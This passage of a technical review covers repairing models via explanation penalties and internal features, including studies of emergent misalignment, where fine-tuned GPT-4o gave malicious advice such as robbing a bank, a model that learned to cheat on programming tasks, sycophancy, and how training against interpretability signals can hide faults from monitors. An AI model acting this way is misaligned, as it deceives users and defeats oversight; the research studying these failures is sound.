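| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attribution and the mask | Makes the explanation resemble the mask |

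The Sufficiency and Uncertainty terms alter the pictures and don't use an explanation of the model. The Invariance and Alignment terms penalise the explanation, which Dembinsky and colleagues computed using plain gradients. They also tried all four terms together.

The main test was accuracy on new pictures in which the shortcut matched the clothing only by chance. Sufficiency raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and helped most with the corner square and with strongly linked backgrounds. The two penalties on explanations raised it by at most 1.6 points on average. None of the objectives helped noticeably when there was no shortcut to remove, and none worked reliably against the tint, because hiding the background leaves the tint on the clothing. Combining all four terms helped with some corner squares but often weakened the effect of Sufficiency.

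To test what the networks relied on, the researchers showed them pictures with only the clothing or only the shortcut, and computed

Φ = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

Sufficiency again produced the most reliable shift towards the clothing. This is partly because the clothing-only test pictures have the same plain background as the pictures that Sufficiency adds to training, so the gain on complete pictures is more convincing.

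The order reversed for plausibility, measured as the share of the attribution that falls on the clothing. Invariance and Alignment raised it by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency had a smaller effect. The improvement was clearest in explanations that use gradients, like those in the penalty. It was weaker and less consistent in LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which change parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. If the networks had stopped using the shortcut, all of these methods should have detected the change.

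This can happen because both penalties depend on the relative size of the attributions. Suppose the gradients on a corner square and on a shirt are both 2, so each receives half of the attribution. If training raises the shirt's gradient to 6, the square's share falls to a quarter, but a change in the square still moves the network's output as much as before.

Dembinsky and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Plausible explanations may be useful evidence about a model trained without a penalty on its explanations, but they are much weaker evidence about a model trained with one, because the penalty rewards plausibility directly. People may still trust these explanations. In an experiment with 106 people, Schramowski and colleagues simulated a model that improved from 50% to 100% accuracy. People's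 trust that it had learned the right rule rose significantly if they saw correct explanations or none, but not if the explanations settled on a wrong rule. A penalty that improves only the explanation could therefore remove a warning that people would otherwise act on.

### Why fidelity can fall after a repair

The fourth test measured fidelity. The researchers removed pixels in order of their attribution, starting with the highest, and recorded after each step whether the prediction was still the same. Then they did it again starting with the lowest. If an explanation has high fidelity, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. The score adds up the difference over n steps, with most weight on the early ones:

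DDS = Σ (L_i − M_i) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

where M_i is 1 if the prediction survives step i of the first run and 0 if it doesn't, and L_i is the same for the second run.

Fidelity did not reliably rise when behaviour or plausibility improved. With a strongly linked background, Sufficiency increased ResNet18's accuracy and its reliance on the clothing over the background, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With the strongest corner square, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity still fell.

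Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in the second case the explanation shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour did. The network was still somewhat sensitive to the square, but the new heatmaps no longer showed this. Fidelity can also start high for a bad reason. If a network depends on a small square and the heatmap highlights it, removing a few pixels immediately changes the prediction, which produces an excellent fidelity score.

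How pixels are removed may also matter. The main test replaced them with the average colour, which Sufficiency also uses to fill the background during training. A network trained on such pictures may keep its prediction for longer as pixels are removed, which would lower the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding random noise to the pixels instead led to similar conclusions.

The benchmark has other limits. Real masks are less accurate than the benchmark's, and real shortcuts may overlap with the object or combine several cues. Dembinsky and colleagues used only one type of explanation in the penalties and didn't tune the combined objective as a whole. They also report each objective at the penalty strength that did best on the test pictures with random shortcuts. This probably makes all the accuracy gains look slightly too large, and a developer who hasn't yet found the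 shortcut would have no such pictures for choosing the strength. The researchers still think penalties on explanations can be useful, and cite work on finding the tips of cracks in materials, where the target explanation came from the physics of the crack.

### The same disagreement in X-rays

Medical images are a less artificial test. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected models that generalised better to have better heatmaps, but found little sign of this in X-rays.

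In their first X-ray task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test data 90% came from the other. In the second task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray served as the shortcut in the same way. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the shortcut misled the network. They also measured the overlap between the heatmap and a mask of the relevant region, where 1 is a perfect match.

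| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. ActDiff makes the network's internal activations similar for an image and a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The networks in the last row trained only on such shuffled copies.

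For pneumonia, ActDiff gave the best AUC but a slightly worse overlap than ordinary training, while GradMask gave the best overlap but did no better than guessing. For hearts, training on shuffled copies gave the best result but barely changed the overlap. This fits Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment, where Sufficiency, which alters the input, also worked better than penalising the explanation. But masking harms performance when there is no shortcut to remove. On a version of the pneumonia data without the link, training on shuffled copies reduced AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, while the two gradient penalties left it at 0.75.

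On simple synthetic pictures with a marker in one corner, better overlap did go with better AUC. This is probably because the marker was confined to one place, whereas two hospitals' X-rays may differ in brightness or contrast everywhere, including inside the mask, much like the tint in the clothing pictures. Viviano and colleagues note that their methods can't remove a confounder inside the mask, and that a filter learned inside it may also respond to similar patterns outside. Their datasets were small and the shifts unusually large, so they don't conclude that heatmaps and generalisation are unrelated in general.

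### The reply that faithful explanations help

Shrestha and colleagues had found that explanation penalties improved models that answer questions about pictures just as much when random masks replaced the human ones, which suggested that the gain did not come from human knowledge. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) studied the same kind of model in *VisFIS* and take a more favourable view of these penalties.

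Ying and colleagues combined the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested, several adapted from earlier work. They measured accuracy on questions about generated scenes of simple objects, using a different mix of question types in the test than in the training data. Plausibility here is the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and human ones, multiplied by 100.

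| Training | Accuracy on shifted questions (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.80 | 28.82 |
| Random parts of the picture hidden | 39.08 | 17.32 |
| Uncertainty | 38.34 | 8.56 |
| Invariance | 38.88 | 28.60 |
| Sufficiency | 40.91 | 16.27 |
| Alignment | 41.61 | 37.20 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.78 | 22.67 |

With random masks instead of human ones, the combined method scored only 33.28%, worse than ordinary training, so the human masks mattered. But they account for only part of Sufficiency's 4.1-point gain, since hiding random parts of the picture, which needs no human input, produced 2.3 of those points. Dembinsky and colleagues made no such comparison, so some of their gain from Sufficiency may also come from training on partly hidden pictures.

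Alignment was the best single objective here, although it did little for accuracy in the clothing pictures. The models in VisFIS received a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, so the penalty acted on whole objects, and such a penalty may be harder to satisfy without changing the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues also changed the mix of questions for their tests rather than planting a shortcut in the picture. They acknowledge that their conclusions may not carry over to models that use pixels.

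Even in this favourable case, plausibility was a poor guide to which model was better. The most accurate version had less plausible explanations than the model trained in the ordinary way, and across all the models the correlation between plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14. Ying and colleagues argue that the relationship depends on how faithful the explanation is. They sorted 4 million predictions by fidelity. Among those with the most faithful explanations, about 90% were correct when the explanation was fully plausible and about 12.5% when it was least plausible. Among those with unfaithful explanations, plausibility made almost no difference to accuracy.

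This is good evidence that a plausible explanation is more informative when it is also faithful. It is weaker evidence that training for plausibility causes the improvement, as Ying and colleagues recognise, because a model that answers correctly will usually have relied on the right object, and a faithful explanation will show this however the model was trained. Dembinsky and colleagues' results suggest that fidelity itself may fall during training, so a developer would have to measure it again for every new version.

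A developer can also test a model's behaviour directly, without explanations, for example by checking whether it still answers correctly when it sees only the relevant objects. Ying and colleagues checked whether three such tests, run on ordinary test data, predict accuracy on the shifted questions. Adding the tests to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted questions, compared with 0.852 when the three tests were added. The tests may still show whether a particular repair did what the developer intended, but to find out whether the new version generalises better, the developer needs test data in which the shortcut no longer works.

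## Correcting language models through their internal features

A penalty on attributions needs a mask that marks the parts of the input the model shouldn't rely on. Nobody can draw one for a language model that flatters its users or invents facts, because these faults aren't located in particular words of the prompt. Researchers have instead looked for these faults in the model's internal activations and used what they found to change the next training run.

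### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer passes on a list of numbers called an activation. In the model Qwen2.5-14B, the list has 5,120 entries. An activation h is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and its projection on a direction v measures how far it lies along that direction:

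p = h · v / |v|

Some directions correspond to traits. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe a recipe from a 2025 study by Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who called such directions persona vectors. To find the direction for "evil", the developer prompts the model to answer a set of questions maliciously, then prompts it to answer them decently. A second model discards the answers that don't fit. The developer averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts:

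v = mean(h, malicious answers) − mean(h, decent answers)

Suppose an activation had only two entries, h = (5, 0), and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of h onto v is 3. Adding 2v to h, which is called steering, gives (6.2, 1.6) and raises the projection to 5. Subtracting 3v from h instead gives (3.2, −2.4) and lowers the projection to 0, which is called ablation.

A developer can only compute a persona vector for a trait that they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this limitation. It approximates each activation as a sum of feature directions,

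h ≈ Σ f_i · d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength, which is zero for most features. The set of features depends on the data used to train the autoencoder, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a fault that rarely shows up in those data may have no feature of its own.

### Emergent misalignment and its repair

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it.

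Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect is not specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested each version on 44 unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Versions trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers, even though the model then saw only scores for its own answers, not bad answers written by someone else.

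To find out what had changed, the OpenAI researchers used model diffing, the study of what changed inside a model between two versions:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same questions, and record the strength of each sparse autoencoder feature.
2. Rank the features by how much their average strength rose. Of 2.1 million features, the researchers kept 1,000.
3. Steer the original model towards each feature and see whether it becomes misaligned. Steer the fine-tuned model away from the feature and see whether it recovers.
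4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most.

Ten features had the strongest effect. The researchers named the top one "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Several others were active on sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned versions from the others. The researchers propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

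In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues independently found much the same in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering it the other way brought misaligned models back to nearly normal rates.

Repairing the model was much simpler than diagnosing it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the version trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The version repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with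 secure code.

This repair didn't need the features, which the researchers used neither to choose the examples nor to train the model. A developer who knew only that the model had learned from insecure code could have tried secure code next. The features did help to explain why training on a narrow task had changed the model's behaviour more widely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was also an easy case, because they already knew about the bad behaviour, could reproduce it with a fixed list of questions, and compared versions separated by only a short fine-tuning run.

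### Flagging training data

The features may be more useful before a repair is needed. A developer can check training data by running each example through the model and projecting the activations on a trait direction. Since some questions raise the projection whatever the answer is, it makes sense to compare the answer y in the training data with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same question x:

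score = [ mean h(x, y) − mean h(x, y′) ] · v / |v|

If the training answer has a projection of 7 and the model's own answer has a projection of 2, the score is the difference, 5. The developer can then inspect or remove the examples with the highest scores.

The OpenAI study tested a related idea, using the toxic persona feature to flag a whole training run. The researchers trained each model on 6,000 examples, a mixture of good and bad. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when models still scored zero on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored zero on the same test.

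This is good evidence that a feature can give an earlier warning than a test of the model's answers. It is less clear that the feature is better than having people or another language model check the training examples, because the early-warning result doesn't include that comparison. The researchers also had to find the feature first. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without their misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but somebody would then have had to recognise them in the list.

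To trace the harmful features further back, Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents from an open collection of pre-training text. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A developer could filter out such documents, but this result doesn't show that a model trained without them would be safer, and that model might be worse at understanding fiction.

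### Steering during training

Sometimes a developer wants to keep data that teach an unwanted trait, because the data also teach something useful. Preventative steering is meant for this case. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait to the activations of one layer,

h′ = h + ε · v

and removes it when training ends. It seems odd to push a model towards "evil" in order to prevent it. As a rough picture, suppose that the training answers call for an evil level of 5 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training raises the level by 4. If steering has already added 6, the model is at 7, so training lowers it by 2. After the developer removes the vector, the model is left at −1.

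Grant and colleagues checked this picture by measuring the direction in which training pushes the activations:

C = cos( −∂L/∂h, v )

where L is the training loss. A positive value means that training strengthens the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, malicious training data gave a positive value, and preventative steering made it negative. The same reversal occurred for six traits and in three other models. When the researchers forced the sign of this component during training, the trait changed as expected. But when they removed the component altogether, steering still gave some protection, so it is only part of the explanation.

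The natural baseline is inoculation prompting, which needs no interpretability. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out afterwards. To compare the two fairly, Grant and colleagues first trained the model on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. A selective method should block the malice but still let the model learn the harmless habit of using capitals. They set the strength of each method so that both blocked about the same share of the capitals:

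| | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters learned (%) | 99.4 | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| "Evil" score after moderately malicious data (0–100) | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| "Evil" score after extremely malicious data (0–100) | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

At this strength, the two methods protected the model about equally well, and both blocked nearly half of the harmless habit. Stronger settings stopped the malice almost completely but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals. The direction mattered, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place.

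Steering clearly worked better than inoculation prompts in models that already had the trait, as when a developer repairs a faulty version. Grant and colleagues took a model that had learned from the extremely malicious data and trained it further on the same kind of data. Compared with unprotected training, steering lowered its score by 61.0 points and inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7. For each example, the researchers had drawn the prompt at random from a set of three, which works less well than using a single fixed prompt. But in a milder case, single fixed prompts still lowered the score by only 4.8 points, compared with 28.2 for steering.

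### Side effects on other behaviour

Earlier tests of preventative steering had mainly measured capability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured whether the model still refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination (making up facts) or sycophancy (flattering the user), and varied the steering strength. For each model and trait, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths. The models' answers stayed coherent.

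Their refusals changed much more. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The table compares training without steering and with the strongest steering, in per cent:

| Model | Trait in the data | Trait left after steering | HarmBench, no steering | HarmBench, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
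| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

Without steering, fine-tuning had raised the traits to between 89% and 100%, so steering against hallucination reduced hallucination much less than it reduced compliance with harmful requests. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering mostly undid this. The side effects were less reassuring in the sycophancy results, where the 14-billion-parameter model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on a second test, XSTest, but did not change on HarmBench. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones show that a developer can't judge this kind of repair by the target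 trait and an exam score alone.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering. The developer collects the directions of the unwanted concept in a matrix U, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

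h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

The model can't use the concept while it learns, so training has to reduce the loss in some other way. As with steering, the developer stops the intervention when training ends.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the same operation on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf found the directions by giving the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, so the difference in activations reflected only the description. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than random ones would. Nadaf extracted them before any harmful fine-tuning, so the model already contained the structure that the harmful data would later strengthen.

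Ordinary fine-tuning on narrow bad data made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Removing the directions throughout training left none of the 2,100 test answers misaligned and raised the average coherence score from 85.9 to 96.3. Removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Three attempts to edit the structure out of the weights after training all failed.

The perfect score came with a serious weakness, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. That was harmless in this experiment, where the behaviour was bad advice, but in a real repair the developer wants the model to learn something. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of setting the learning rate to zero, which also prevents emergent misalignment but teaches the model nothing.

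They therefore used training data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, in nine setups with models from several families. In one setup, the model should learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned from the reckless advice about extreme sports in its training data. They compared CAFT, preventative steering, inoculation prompting, and a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral text. Of these four, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs on average, followed by CAFT and then the penalty.

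Riché and colleagues' own method did better still, and it doesn't use interpretability either. They train a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach them while the model learns from the real data, and then discard them. The confidence intervals are wide, and researchers tend to get good results with their own methods, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that a developer needs a named internal direction to control what a model learns.

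The interpretability methods had a clearer advantage when no prompt could bring out the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to produce hate speech even when instructed to. In the three setups where this was the case, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. CAFT did slightly better, and preventative steering worked well in two of them.

CAFT also removes a concept where it is useful. A model that reads medical notes may need to use a patient's sex for some diagnoses but shouldn't use it as a shortcut for others. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes changing the weight updates instead of the activations, so that the model keeps the concept but doesn't learn the false link. This method finds the direction from the weight update, without labels. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight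 updates, it had no effect (26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7% without the change). The two methods choose their directions differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that where one intervenes matters as much as the direction.

### Feature readings as a reward

Steering and ablation change the activations during training. A more direct approach is to reward the model for what its activations show. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce invented facts in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Their system uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations:

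1. One probe finds the factual claims in a reply, and a second estimates the probability that each claim is invented.
2. When that probability is high, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. Another probe estimates whether the retraction or correction solves the problem.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model to get a higher reward.

The reward is a product, so a response has to do well on all three parts:

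reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma model judges the first two parts by reading the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, used web search to check replies to about 20,000 questions, and the probes were trained on these checked replies. With the trained probes, scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the judge throughout.

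The complete system reduced invented claims by 58%, but retraining accounts for only part of this:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The retrained model invents fewer claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into a reply make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections fix or retract invented claims | 13 |

The last two sources require the probes to keep running after training. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no retraining. A developer who wants a new version that works by itself should therefore expect a reduction closer to 10%.

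Retraining had little effect on the model's other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. The retrained model made about as many claims per reply as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with a baseline that doesn't use the activations, in which Gemma grades its own corrections from 1 to 10. They generated 256 corrections for each invented claim and used each method to pick the best. The probes' choices were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often, which suggests that the activations contain information that Gemma's grades don't reflect. However, this test only compares ways of choosing among finished corrections, and a reward that is good for choosing may not be equally good for training.

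### Steering a deployed model

A developer can also steer a model each time it runs, which leaves the weights unchanged and so doesn't produce a new model version. The developer can adjust the strength of the steering or switch it off, but the fault returns as soon as the steering is off.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, uses steering to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Many models repeatedly check results that are already right. Vitenko found a direction N that makes such checks less likely and added it at paragraph breaks:

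h′ = h + α · |h| · N

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. The direction suppressed useful checks as well as useless ones, and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points on competition problems, where checking is more often useful.

Tang and colleagues steered deployed models away from hallucination and sycophancy, and the traits fell below 6% in every case. They steered the original models, in which the traits started at only 4% to 34%, which may partly explain why these results look far better than their results for steering during training. In one case the steering also reduced coherence, with Llama's score falling to 40% when they steered it strongly against hallucination.

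### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Goodfire's work on feature rewards started a debate about whether developers should train on such signals. Goodfire's broader aim, which it calls "intentional design", is to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each data point. It compares current training to driving with a poorly connected steering wheel. Emergent misalignment shows why this aim appeals to supporters. Examples of insecure code specify what the model should write, but not whether it should learn a coding habit or a malicious character. A signal from inside the model might let the developer reinforce one lesson without the other.

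*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues that optimising against any interpretability technique eventually makes the technique worse. As with penalties on heatmaps, the fault could remain after the tool stopped revealing it. The post leaves open whether this problem would affect one of Goodfire's ideas, which is to split each training update into meaningful parts and apply only some of them. This differs from penalising a bad reading, but may not differ enough to avoid the problem.

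There is little evidence so far on either side. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could not change the activations the probes read. They used Gemini, rather than the probes, to count the invented claims after training, and the number had fallen. The reward probes also chose corrections about as well from the retrained model's activations as from the original's. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one model, one behaviour and 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation could plausibly change them. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both the reward and the final count.

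The closest evidence for the critics' view comes from image classifiers. When Dembinsky and colleagues penalised attributions, the heatmaps improved more than the behaviour did. Heatmaps differ from probes on a frozen model, but the result shows that the problem can occur in practice.

The objection applies to some methods more than others. Flagging data uses the signal once, before training begins. Preventative steering and CAFT fix a direction in advance and leave the training objective unchanged, so the objective doesn't reward a better reading on that direction. A reward or penalty based on the reading directly trains the model to improve that reading, so a developer who uses one should keep at least one other test out of the training, preferably a test of behaviour.

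In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda supports research into training methods that use a model's internals in any way, including adding a probe's score directly to the loss. He doesn't know whether using these methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He doesn't expect them to bring either benefit or danger soon, because he thinks they would be very awkward to fit into the systems that companies now use to train their largest models.

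## Comparing feature attributions between two versions

A repaired model should rely on different evidence from the old version, however it was repaired. A developer can check this by comparing the two versions' feature attributions. Attributions also change for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as a different random seed in training, so the developer has to control the comparison and find out how much difference to expect when nothing important has changed.

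### What to keep the same

The comparison should change the model and nothing else. A workable protocol is:

1. Choose inputs that neither version saw in training, and use the same ones for both. If the repair targeted a shortcut, include inputs that contain it.
2. Use the same explainer (the method that computes the attributions) with the same settings and random seed.
3. Use the same reference baseline, which is what the explainer puts in place of a feature when it treats the feature as missing.
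4. Explain the same output, such as the score for "malignant", even for inputs where the two versions predict different classes.
5. Compare the two attributions for each input, and only then average the results, both overall and by group.
6. Make the same comparison between several training runs of each version, to measure the noise floor.

The baseline is easy to overlook because software often recomputes it from the latest data. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives feature j the score

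w_j · (x_j − b_j)

where w_j is the feature's weight, x_j is its value and b_j is its average in a background sample. Suppose that a loan model gives income a weight of 0.1 per thousand pounds and an applicant earns £40,000. If the average income in the background sample is £30,000, the applicant's income scores +1. If the developer switches to a newer sample with an average of £50,000, it scores −1. Income has gone from a reason for approval to a reason against it, although the model is the same.

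Comparing attributions for each input before averaging matters because averages can hide changes. Suppose a feature scores +2 for half of the patients and −2 for the other half, and the new version swaps the signs. The average score is 0 and the average size of the score is 2 for both versions, yet the feature's role has reversed for every patient. An overall average can also hide a change in one group. If attributions have a similarity of 0.95 between versions for 90% of X-rays but only 0.45 for the other 10%, which come from a second hospital, the average is still 0.90.

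### Measuring the difference

The table lists four common measures. In the formulas, d is the difference between a feature's two ranks, n is the number of features, e and e′ are the two lists of scores, and A and B are the sets of features or pixels that each explanation picks out.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) | The size of the scores |
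| Top-k overlap | (number of features in both A and B) / k | The order within the top k, and everything below it |
| Cosine similarity | e · e′ / (length of e × length of e′) | A change that multiplies all scores by the same positive number |
| Intersection over union, for images | (pixels in both A and B) / (pixels in A or B) | How bright the highlighted pixels are |

Here is an invented example for one loan applicant:

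| Feature | Old score | Old rank | New score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Credit score | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Debt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Age of account | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Four features have moved by one rank each, so Σd² = 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The cosine similarity is 53/55, or 0.96. The top-3 overlap is 1 because both lists have the same three features at the top, but the top-1 overlap is 0. A developer could report agreement anywhere from 0 to 1 for this applicant depending on the measure, and should choose the measure before seeing the results. If applicants receive their three main reasons, top-3 overlap is a sensible choice.

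Signs need a separate check because ranking features by the absolute size of their scores ignores them. If the new score for income were −4 instead of 4, the Spearman correlation between the rankings would still be 0.8, but the cosine similarity would fall to 0.24.

For images, the developer first turns each heatmap into a region, for instance by keeping its 100 brightest pixels. If two such regions share 60 pixels, the top-k overlap is 0.6 and the intersection over union is 60/140, or 0.43. Relying on a single measure can badly mislead the developer. For example, the heatmaps from Adebayo and colleagues' clothing and digit models had high structural similarity but almost no rank correlation.

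The number of features also affects how to interpret overlap. Two random top-five lists drawn from 23 features share 22% of their entries on average, but two drawn from six features must share at least 80%, so a high overlap there means little.

### The noise floor

In the loan example, the Spearman correlation between the versions is 0.8. To check whether the update explains the difference, the developer can retrain the old version several times with different random seeds. If the correlation between these reruns is also 0.8, the comparison shows no effect of the update, because retraining alone changes the ranking just as much. If the correlation between reruns is 0.97, the 0.8 is evidence that the update had an effect.

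A few runs of each version can be enough. With five runs of each, the developer has ten pairs of runs within each version and 25 pairs across versions. If the update matters, the pairs across versions should be less similar than the pairs within them. To test this, the developer can divide the ten runs into two groups of five in every possible way and count how many divisions separate the runs as clearly as the division by version does. There are 126 possible divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three runs of each version there are only ten divisions, so even a perfect separation would be weak evidence.

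Each feature's average rank across the runs is also worth checking. Both comparisons could average 0.8 even if reruns swap neighbouring features at random while the update always moves credit score above income.

Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, studied how explanations vary over repeated training. For each of ten ways of splitting a dataset into training and test data, the study trained a logistic regression 1,000 times. SHAP then gave each trained model a list of average feature importances on the test data. Bensmail grouped these lists with a clustering algorithm and measured two things. The silhouette score shows how well separated the groups are, with a maximum of 1. The entropy shows how evenly the runs are spread among the k groups:

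H = − Σ p_j · log p_j / log k

where p_j is the share of runs in group j. It is 0 if all runs fall into one group and 1 if they are spread equally.

One dataset describes 569 breast tumours. The other, COMPAS, covers about 7,200 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. The ranges in the table cover the ten splits:

| | Breast tumours | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
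| Groups of explanations, regularisation varied | 2 | 2 |
| Silhouette score | 0.76–0.82 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Entropy | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.91 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 96–98 | 68–70 |
| Groups of explanations, regularisation fixed | 1 | 1 |

The last row matters most for a noise floor. The runs that formed two groups differed in regularisation strength as well as seed. When Bensmail fixed the strength, all 1,000 runs in every split gave practically the same explanation. This is expected because the training algorithm was deterministic and always finds the same solution for the same data and settings. The seed-only noise floor for this kind of model is therefore close to zero, and the two groups show the effect of regularisation strength, a hyper-parameter.

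Bensmail argues that the hyper-parameter doesn't explain the groups, since each contains runs from the whole range of strengths. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. With a deterministic algorithm, two runs on the same data with the same strength can't end up in different groups. The plot for the tumour data also shows the strength changing smoothly across the explanations. The clustering produces two to eight groups unless the explanations are almost identical, so it would split up even a continuous spread.

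The study also included random forests, where the seed does matter because each tree is trained on a random sample of the data. Their explanations again formed separate dense regions, but the hyper-parameters varied too, so these results don't give a noise floor for the seed alone either.

EvoXplain is still useful evidence that equally accurate models can have different explanations, and that the difference can matter. In one split of the tumour data, Bensmail compared a typical model from each group. Both were about 95% accurate, but one gave a malignant tumour a 72% probability of being malignant and the other gave it 4%. Such disagreements varied a lot in size, and in another split the largest was only about 5 percentage points. A developer who changes the regularisation along with the data can't tell which change altered the explanations.

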